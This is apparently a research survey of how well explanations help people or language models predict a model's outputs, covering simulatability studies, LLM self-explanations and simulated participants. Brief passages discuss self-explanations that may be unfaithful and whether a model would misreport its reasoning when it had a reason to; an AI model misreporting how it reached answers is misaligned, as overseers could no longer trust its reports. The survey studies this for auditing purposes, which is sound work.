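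Hase and Bansal slightly overstate their case when they write that any improvement must come from the explanations because nothing else changed between the rounds. Participants also saw the same material a second time, which alone could have helped them. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown whether it did. The prototype result is also harder to interpret because the prototype method is itself a classifier, so those participants were predicting a different network, which may have been easier to predict.

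All five methods show a gain in the counterfactual test, averaging about 6 points, while the average gain in the forward test is close to zero. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples during the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. This is plausible, but the difference between the tests could also be noise.

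In one item, the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and its prediction stayed positive when the text was changed to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME's explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words, and both remained in the edited version. After people saw LIME or prototype explanations, 5 of 6 answers were right, up from 3 of 6 before.

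In another review, an edit changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the prediction flipped to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right, and no method improved on the first round. Anchor's only explanation was that the review contained "bittersweet". This gave a condition that was enough for a positive prediction, but people needed to know what the model would predict without that word. The bank example's "Income is above 40" has the same weakness.

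Later researchers have kept much of this design. For instance, people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* predict a language model's answers before and after reading its own explanations.

### When people can see the whole rule

Low scores in Hase and Bansal's tests could mean that the explanations left out information people needed, or that people couldn't use the information they were given. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ruled out the first possibility in their own study, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, by showing participants a complete set of rules on the screen that they only had to apply.

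The rules were about aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about people. In one setting, a machine-learning system had supposedly learned what food each alien likes in various situations, and in the other, which drugs to give for various symptoms. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, with the same logical structure in both settings. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, includes a rule that recommends either spices or vegetables with grains if the alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny. Every question was about a different alien, and a glossary listed which foods counted as grains.

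Participants did three tasks with these rules. In simulation, they chose foods or drugs that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a suggested meal or prescription fitted. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether the answer to that check would change if one fact about the alien were different, such as "anxious" instead of "hoarse".

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They excluded more than half from the analysis, nearly all for failing the practice questions, which left 367. The results therefore apply to people who are reasonably comfortable with formal logic.

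Among correct answers, more complicated rules generally took longer:

| Change to the rules | Drug setting | Food setting |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out inside the rules instead of named separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | +1.9 | +0.9 |

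New concepts slowed people the most. A loan rule might, for example, define a new concept, "stretched", as "debt above 20 or rent above half of income". Going from one such concept to five added over 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds. Repeating terms had no significant effect.

Lage and colleagues expected that naming a concept once and then using the name would save time, but it made people slower. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Each concept also appeared only a couple of times, so using a name had little chance to save time.

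After a correction for the large number of tests, the effects of new concepts remained significant in both settings, but the effects of length did so in only one. Lage and colleagues write that this was the food setting, but the p-values in their table suggest it was the drug setting (below .0001 for both lines and output items, compared with .003 and .04 for food).

None of these features significantly affected accuracy, probably because people took extra time to avoid mistakes. In earlier experiments with models of house prices, by contrast, people simulated longer models less accurately. The type of question did affect accuracy here. In five of the six experiments, people got significantly fewer counterfactual questions right than simulation questions, even though the counterfactual questions had only two possible answers. People also usually took longer to answer the counterfactual questions.

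Because the same features slowed people down in all three tasks, Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers can save money by using only the simulation task. That may be fine when the explanation is the complete model, but it is riskier when the explanation is partial or approximate, like the income threshold in the loan example.

### Testing one part of a model

People can also predict, or at least recognise, the behaviour of a single part of a model. An early example is the intrusion test for topic models, which are programs that group words that tend to occur in the same documents. Suppose one group contains "goal", "striker", "penalty", "keeper" and "midfield". The researcher adds a word from elsewhere, such as "mortgage", shuffles the list and asks people to find the intruder. A random guess will be right one time in six. If most people find the intruder, the group makes sense to them.

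Doshi-Velez and Kim treat the intrusion test as a form of forward simulation because people have to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. But people get no explanation, and they can succeed only if the model groups words roughly as they would. A group that reflects a real but odd pattern in the documents would fail the test. So the test partly measures how plausible the model's groups are, which is reasonable for a topic model but not for an explanation of a loan decision.

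*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a modern version of the prediction task for image models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down an image model's internal activity into separate features. One responded to leafless branches and another to bodies of water. People described what each feature seemed to respond to, then predicted whether its response would be low, medium or high in different parts of ten images. Participants took 25 minutes on average for these two features alone, and an image model can have thousands.

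### Results from 2026

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a much larger test on tabular data than Hase and Bansal did. One neural network sorted wines by quality and another sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous, each from six measurements. Of the people recruited online, 340 passed a comprehension check and about 300 failed it. Some participants got a small decision tree that approximated the network, some got a list of weights to multiply by the measurements and add up, and some got a mixture. They did 40 forward trials, with feedback on the network's answer, and then 40 counterfactual trials. In some trials the explanation was on the screen, and in others they relied on memory.

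With the tree on the screen, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs, compared with 63.9% of both from memory. People given weights did about equally well whether they could see them or had to remember them, which suggests that weights are easier to remember. The tree was clearly better than the weights for mushrooms when people could see the explanation (78.7% against 65.6%), but the weights were better for wine when people worked from memory (72.3% against 63.9%). The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the items, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored 90%.

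In the counterfactual trials, participants had to flip the network's output by changing one measurement as little as possible. For wine, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with the tree only 26.8%. For mushrooms, the tree's advantage from the forward test disappeared. These scores aren't directly comparable with forward accuracy, because participants could choose any measurement and any new value. People with the tree knew its exact thresholds and made smaller changes than people with weights did, which probably explains their low score on wine. Rawshan and colleagues infer from their modelling of the results that the network's real thresholds were often somewhere else, so a change that just crossed the tree's threshold often didn't flip the output. An explanation that matches 90% of a model's outputs can therefore still be a poor guide to changing an output.

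Rawshan and colleagues had no group without explanations. Even in the trials from memory, participants had already studied an explanation in other trials, so the results can be used to compare explanations with each other but not to measure a simulatability gain.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an explanation's accuracy matters. Its 200 participants saw wiggly curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a hidden peak or dip that determined its class, among random bumps of similar size. A coloured band showed which part of the curve the AI had used, but not whether that part was a peak or a dip, so the band could appear on the test items without giving away the answer. There was no real AI, so the researchers could set the band's accuracy exactly. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the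 band covered the right part.

After practicing on 20 curves with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 more. They averaged 69% correct when the bands were fully accurate, 62.5% when the bands were 85% accurate, and 54% and 52.5% at the two lower levels. Chance was 50%. The drop from full accuracy to 70% was significant, but the drop to 85% was not, and its interval ran from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Groups of around 50 people were too small to establish a difference of 6 or 7 points.

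The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully accurate bands, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 named the peaks and dips. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to predict without being able to put the rule into words, so a high prediction score doesn't guarantee that someone can describe how the model works.

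Taken with Hase and Bansal's results, these experiments suggest that explanations can help some people predict what a model will do, but that how much they help depends a lot on the data, the format and the question. None of them shows a large, reliable gain over no explanation.

### Can people tell which explanations help them predict?

Researchers could replace the longer tests with ratings if people's ratings showed which explanations improved their predictions. Hase and Bansal had participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". In the counterfactual test, they compared each rating with whether the same participant had correctly predicted the output for the edited input.

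The study found no clear relation between how highly people rated an explanation and how accurately they predicted the model's output. For a rating of 5 instead of 4, the estimated change in accuracy was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Composite explanations had the second-highest average rating on tabular data (5.10), but they raised accuracy by only 0.33 points. LIME, however, had both the highest rating on tabular data (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy.

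Hase and Bansal add that they haven't ruled out an association. Both intervals include zero, but they also include associations large enough to be useful. If accuracy rose 5 percentage points with each extra point on the scale, it would be about 30 percentage points higher for an explanation rated 7 than for one rated 1. When they adjusted for the fact that some people give higher ratings in general, the interval on text was even wider, from −3.9 to +12.2 percentage points for a rating one standard deviation above a person's average.

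Lage and colleagues' participants rated how hard the rules were to use, and their ratings followed the time they took, which is an objective measure. New concepts and longer rules raised both. But the participants were rating effort, which people can feel directly, and people have no such direct sense of whether their prediction is correct. The participants also earned a fixed fee, so a slow question lowered their hourly pay and may have seemed harder for that reason.

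Baer and colleagues' results may help explain why people's ratings of explanations often don't match how accurately they predict. With fully accurate explanations, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations between .28 and .43. At the other three levels of explanation accuracy, the correlations were mostly close to zero. In the two groups with the least accurate explanations, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though both groups predicted at close to chance. Baer and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result replicates, ratings are informative mainly when the explanation is accurate, which someone using a real system usually can't check.

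## Do language models' own explanations help people predict them?

A language model can easily write an explanation of its own answer. The explanation usually reads well, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached that answer. Researchers usually test these explanations with counterfactual simulation, in which people read the explanation and predict how the model will answer a related question.

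These explanations tend to give the answer away, so forward simulation on the original question would be pointless. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, for instance, the prompts required every explanation to end with "So the answer is" and a yes or no. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, add that reading an explanation of every answer would be tedious, so people should also be able to learn something about the model's other answers from a good explanation.

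Another common test has become less useful as models have improved. Researchers planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the hint's influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that newer models fall for such hints less often, which leaves little to measure. Counterfactual simulation can be used even when the model makes no mistakes, as long as its answers depend on the question.

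An accurate explanation does well on this test even when the behaviour it describes is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but if the explanation is true, a safety auditor can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept.

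### One item, step by step

Chen and colleagues give this example from GPT-4:

1. The question is whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca.
2. GPT-4 answers yes.
3. It explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.
4. The related question is whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
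5. A predictor, who may be a person or another language model, guesses that GPT-4 will say yes again, since pork belly is also pork.
6. GPT-4 actually says no, so the prediction is wrong.

The explanation is sensible and its facts are right, but it still gives the reader a false idea of how GPT-4 will behave.

Over many such items, researchers calculate the simulatability gain, which is accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the related question in both cases. Suppose a predictor gets 140 of 200 related questions right without explanations (70%) and 160 right with them (80%). The gain is 10 percentage points, or a net 20 questions. The explanations may, for example, have corrected 30 predictions and made 10 others wrong.

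Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

In the example this is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. The normalised figure accounts for a predictor who already does well having little room to improve. It also makes the same result sound much bigger, so readers need to check which figure a paper reports.

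### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues scored explanations in a different way. Their first measure, precision, counts only the related questions to which the explanation implies an answer:

precision = implied answers that match the model's answers ÷ all implied answers.

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten related questions, and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%, because the other four questions aren't counted.

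The second measure, generality, is high when those questions differ a lot from each other:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions with an implied answer.

Chen and colleagues measured similarity by the words that two questions share, and also by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

An explanation can be general without being precise. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. This explanation is general because it implies how the model will answer questions about sparrows, penguins and ostriches. But if the model answers that penguins and ostriches can't fly, two of those three predictions will be wrong. The explanation "bald eagles and golden eagles can fly" will probably be precise, but it doesn't help people predict the model's answers about any other bird. In Chen and colleagues' data, generality and precision were almost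 unrelated, with correlations between −0.007 and 0.048.

Precision has no baseline, unlike the simulatability gain, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the explanation helped.

### The first study, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. The models answered yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning with general knowledge, and they picked the better of two replies to an online post. They explained their answers either with a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer, or with a post-hoc rationale written after it.

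To get related questions, Chen and colleagues gave each explanation to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for new questions that a reader could probably answer from it. They generated ten per explanation for the first task and six for the second. GPT-3.5's questions were 68% more varied than those from an older program that edits words without looking at the explanation. In the first task, the explanations implied an answer to only about 59% of the questions.

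The human judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had got at least 9 of 11 questions right in a qualifying test. Three of them judged each related question. They had to decide whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and if so which one, which is a stricter task than guessing. They had to follow the explanation where it was relevant and fill gaps with their own common knowledge. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores, but "omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply anything about whether pigs can use chopsticks.

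People still disagreed about what counts as implied. One explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it didn't, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Agreement between judges was moderate on the general-knowledge questions (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and only fair on the other task (0.27). Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for that other task in their main results.

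The judges' common knowledge can also differ from the model's. If a model wrongly believes that pigs are not omnivores, it can deny that pigs use chopsticks and still be consistent with its explanation, but the test will count its answer as a failure. Mayne and colleagues object that such questions partly test the model's knowledge of the world.

As a sanity check, Chen and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had rejected. These forced explanations had a precision of 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for normal ones. The method can therefore detect very bad explanations. This is an easy test, though, because the forced explanations support the opposite of the model's own answer, so it doesn't show that the method can detect smaller differences.

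On the general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, so roughly one in five implied answers was wrong. Precision was higher on the other task, at 85% to 93%, even though the models were less accurate at it. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written after it.

Precision was also almost unrelated to plausibility. Chen and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of four explanations of the same question, one for each combination of model and explanation type, and found that the ratings had a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 with precision. They argue that noise can't account for this, because different people's ratings correlated at almost 0.4. But that figure only measures the noise in the ratings. Each explanation's precision was also noisy, because it came from a small number of questions. This could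 have hidden a modest relationship, though a strong one seems unlikely. The result agrees with Hase and Bansal's finding that people's ratings of explanations had no clear relation to their accuracy at prediction.

### Twenty-eight people, and a gain of two points

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* supplied the missing baseline by asking 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, to predict GPT-4's answers to related yes-or-no questions before and after reading its explanations. Each of the 50 original questions had seven related ones. Language models wrote three of the seven, and the other four followed fixed rules, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

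People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 predictions in each round, the gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct answers. If the predictions were independent, that gain would be statistically significant only if explanations had switched fewer than about 50 predictions between right and wrong. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, some of the improvement could also come from seeing the questions a second time.

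Accuracy depended much more on the type of question than on the explanation:

| Related question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "all" to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reverses a key condition | 36% | 40% |

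One question of the last type asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if someone altered them to the right size, shape and weight. People did worse than a coin toss on such questions, and the explanations helped only slightly.

Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Some explanations misled people who had been right before reading them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous.

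The study also used two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, to predict the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Their gains were far larger than people's, averaging about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But these two models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no.

This scoring rule inflates the gain a lot. In one typical condition, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 47.6% without explanations to 80.7% with them, a gain of 33 points. But the share of questions it answered also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its scores would have been about 69% and 85%, a gain of about 16 points. Explanations did seem to help this judge, but much of the 33-point gain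 came from answering more questions. These results don't show whether such judges can stand in for people.

### The positive case, from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues make the strongest case for self-explanations, but they used no human predictors. They tested 18 models, some among the best available at the time, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five other language models, or in some cases models from the same list, made the predictions.

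Most of the questions came from tables of real records. For example, a model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why. The predictors then had to say what the model would answer about another real patient who differed in one or two features. Other data sets covered diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, staff turnover and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Using real records avoids the odd or impossible cases that software can create when it edits a question, such as a patient with medically inconsistent symptoms.

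Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% when normalised. Average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 74.0% to 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Within the Qwen family, larger models gave better explanations, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

The gain depended on who was predicting:

| Predictor | Answer only | With explanation | Gain (points) |
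|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 |

The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points. Without an explanation, they did roughly as well as the weaker predictors did with one. Explanations may mostly give weaker predictors information that stronger ones can already work out from the question and answer.

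Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors read it and get the related question wrong. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the commercial models. In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. These rates probably include some questions that were simply hard, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation.

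The normalised gain also varied widely by topic. It was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. A smaller test used questions about social stereotypes instead of data from a table, and the normalised gains for two models were 9% and 3%.

In a different setting, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain from adding a model's own explanation, whether the model was a small Qwen model or a very large one. The predictors were five models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, which read transcripts of the model's behaviour and judged yes-or-no claims about what it would do if the input changed. After further training, the two models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were confidently worded and specific but often wrong. The paper suggests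 that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A predictor may already learn a good deal from a full transcript, but very little from a single yes or no about a patient.

### Reasoning, rationales and key sentences

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also compares self-explanations with feature attributions, which a separate method calculates from the model's behaviour. Hong and Roth, who also ran the study with 28 volunteers, turned the attributions into sentences for the comparison. They tested explanations of three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-5-mini as the predictor and no human participants.

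Each model read a Wikipedia passage and answered a question about it, or said that the passage had no answer. The related question was about the same passage. For the attributions, software changed parts of the passage to find the sentence or word that affected the answer most, then reported it using a template. The table shows the gain in the percentage of answers that the predictor got exactly right.

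| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence plus its key word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Hong and Roth conclude that an explanation's content matters more than its fluency, because rewriting the attributions in smoother English removed most of their benefit. They also found that the most influential sentence helped far more than a random one (16.9 points versus 4.5 for Llama), so the attribution method did identify useful sentences.

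The prompts printed in the paper's appendix don't include the passage. The predictor saw only the two questions and the model's answer, so any explanation that quoted or described the passage gave it new facts. In one item, the predictor first guessed that the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded in 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly switched to "no answer". It had learned about the passage rather than about how the model thinks. Someone who already had the passage might have gained much less from the explanation.

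The gain from key sentences also depended on which model made the predictions. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, that gain fell from 16.9 points to 3.9 for Llama, while the gain from chains of thought remained large at 17.9.

The advantage of chains of thought over post-hoc rationales may be specific to this set-up. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two, and neither did the study with 28 volunteers when it used models as judges. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' explanations to users were more helpful than their raw reasoning, which was over five times as long.

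### Does better prediction mean that an explanation is faithful?

Mayne and colleagues treat the normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness. They argue that a faithful explanation reveals the criteria behind an answer, and that someone who knows those criteria should be better at predicting other answers. That seems right, but an explanation can improve predictions for other reasons.

A model's explanation of its own answer might help with prediction simply because any sensible explanation would. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations gave a normalised gain of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. Self-explanations did better in all five families, and the differences were statistically clear, which is some evidence that models can report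 things about themselves that an outsider can't. But explanations from a model with no access to the workings of the one it was explaining gave about 90% of the benefit. In plain accuracy, the advantage of self-explanation was only about half a percentage point to a little over one point.

Hong and Roth found the same general pattern, with a bigger difference. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

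Explanations can also correct a predictor's tendency to expect the model's answer to change. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' predictors wrongly expected a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Some of that improvement may reflect real knowledge of the model's criteria, but a persuasive argument for the original answer could have had a similar effect.

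A false explanation can still help people predict a model's decisions if the stated reason is correlated with the real one. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants from certain neighbourhoods but explains each refusal by low income. If most people in those neighbourhoods have low incomes, readers will predict most decisions correctly without learning the real rule. To expose the false explanation, a researcher would have to ask readers to predict the decision for a well-paid applicant from one of those neighbourhoods.

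Wrong predictions don't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured. The model's inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall from 100%, but probably less than half.

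All of these tests also used questions on which the models had no obvious reason to misreport how they reached their answers. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a model that explains its answers well on such questions would do so when it had a reason to misreport them.

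## Can simulated participants replace people?

Mayne and colleagues, and Hong and Roth, used simulated participants, which are programs that take a person's place in a test of explanations.

Simulated participants are attractive mainly because they let researchers test far more conditions than they could with people. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of explanation in 18 simulated conditions, or 72 combinations. The later study with people needed 287 recruits to get 156 who passed the comprehension checks, or about ten per group. At that rate, testing all 72 combinations on people would have taken about 1,300 recruits. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), researchers who don't use simulation usually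 test only a few explanation methods, often chosen because they are popular.

Some researchers simulate participants by training a small model on the information a participant would see. Others prompt a language model, which already has a lot of general knowledge. A third option is a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps people take when they read an explanation, remember earlier cases and decide.

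### Training a program on what participants see

Chen, Johnson and colleagues call their method SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations. It works like this:

1. The researcher chooses a question with a known right answer, such as what a model will predict for a given person.
2. For each explanation method, the researcher builds a set of examples that contain what a participant would see, such as the person's details and the explanation.
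3. A separate program, called an agent, learns from each set to give the right answer. Another agent learns from examples without explanations.
4. The researcher tests every agent on new examples and compares their accuracy.

An agent starts with no knowledge of the subject. If it does better with an explanation than without one, the explanation must contain information that helps answer the question.

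Chen, Johnson and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first was forward simulation on tabular data, with Hase and Bansal's results as the human benchmark. In the second, the agent had to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. In the third, it had to detect whether a model's training data contained an error. The faulty data gave 10% of high earners the average age, 38, in place of their own. For the last two tasks, the researchers ran their own online studies, with 20 people for each kind of explanation.

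Two of the explanation methods are new here. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input's features. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a separate curve for each feature, and people can inspect the curves.

| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
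| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Finding the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The large gaps between agents also appeared between groups of people. LIME was the only method that helped people with the second task, while only SHAP and GAM helped with the third. The agents picked out the right methods for each task, so a fixed belief that LIME is good (or bad) can't explain both results.

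Small differences between agents did not reliably predict differences between people. In the second task, the agents ranked SHAP above GAM and GAM above no explanation, but people's averages were in the opposite order. None of those differences between people was significant, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between agents. They also warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict people's. With SHAP, for instance, the agent found the data error every time, while people found it about two-thirds of the time.

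The forward-simulation result is weaker evidence than it looks. Hase and Bansal hid the explanations from participants during their forward test, but the agents saw an explanation of every test item, which may be why the LIME agent got a perfect score. The human results also combine forward and counterfactual answers, and LIME's advantage in them was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

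The agents also helped design the study of the data error. Their accuracy with SHAP was 84% when they saw 10 records per question and almost perfect when they saw 100. The researchers therefore gave people scatter plots of 1,000 records instead of a handful of individual cases.

### Predicting which explanation suits a task

SimEvals can show that LIME beats SHAP on a task without showing why. Nofshin and colleagues wanted results that would apply to new methods, so they compared properties of explanations rather than specific methods. All their explanations were feature attributions, built to be as faithful as possible while also being sparse (most features score zero), robust (similar inputs get similar explanations), both or neither.

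The simulated user was a decision tree that could apply at most two tests in a row. It learned from only ten examples, about as many as a person would study in one sitting, and received numbers rounded to one significant figure. A second version added up only the two largest scores in an explanation, to imitate someone short of time or attention.

In the simulations, different tasks seemed to need explanations with different properties. An employee checking whether a loan model used an applicant's gender needs an explanation that includes even a tiny effect, so faithfulness matters most. For counterfactual questions, robust explanations did best because they described the model's general trend instead of its small local variations. In forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations did equally well, but sparse ones did better when the simulated user had limited attention.

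Nofshin and colleagues then tested four of these predictions on people, who used the explanations to diagnose imaginary aliens. The researchers put some participants under time pressure to imitate limited attention.

| Prediction | All participants | Top-scoring half of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature: faithful is best | Held | Held |
| Counterfactual: robust is best | Held only in part; robust clearly beat sparse | Held |
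| Forward, no time pressure: faithful and sparse are equally good and beat the rest | Faithful beat one of the other two kinds; sparse beat neither | Faithful beat both; sparse beat neither |
| Forward, time pressure: sparse is best | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

One of the four predictions held fully, and another held fully only among the better participants. The third is unresolved, partly because groups of ten are too small to show that two explanations are equally good. The results for participants as a whole didn't support the fourth.

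The four predictions were based on 17 differences between pairs of explanations in the simulations. Seven of these differences were significant among all participants and 13 among the top half, and none was significant in the opposite direction. This is a decent record for a crude decision tree, but it falls short of the abstract's claim that the method "accurately predicts user preferences across three tasks".

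The top-half results also call for some caution. Selecting people by their scores makes each group more uniform, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. It also left only about five people per group. The researchers had favoured test questions that the simulated user answered correctly with the predicted best explanation and wrongly with the others. Choosing questions this way is reasonable for checking whether an effect carries over to people, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on ordinary questions.

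### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

Unlike a freshly trained agent, a prompted language model has prior knowledge that can let it predict well without an explanation. Suppose one has to predict the bank model's decisions on 100 applicants. Without an explanation, it predicts refusal for people with low incomes or large debts, and it is right 88 times because the bank's model behaves much as lenders usually do. It is right 90 times after reading "Income is above 40" and 89 times after reading "A steady earner is reliable".

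If a researcher reported only the 90%, the first explanation would look excellent. Comparing it with the second would show almost no difference, even though someone who knew nothing about lending would learn far more from the first.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real tests. Four language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers on tasks such as sorting film reviews by sentiment or short biographies by occupation. In the full version of the test, a simulator read 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicted the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier was right on half the texts.

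The clearest sign of a problem was that simulators scored above 70% on several data sets when the prompt described the task and named the classes but gave no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Half of the classifier's outputs were correct, so matching all of those would give a score of only 50%. The simulators must therefore have matched more than 40% of its errors as well. This can happen when both systems make the same mistake, such as misclassifying a surgeon's biography that reads like a general physician's. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs doesn't prevent these shared errors.

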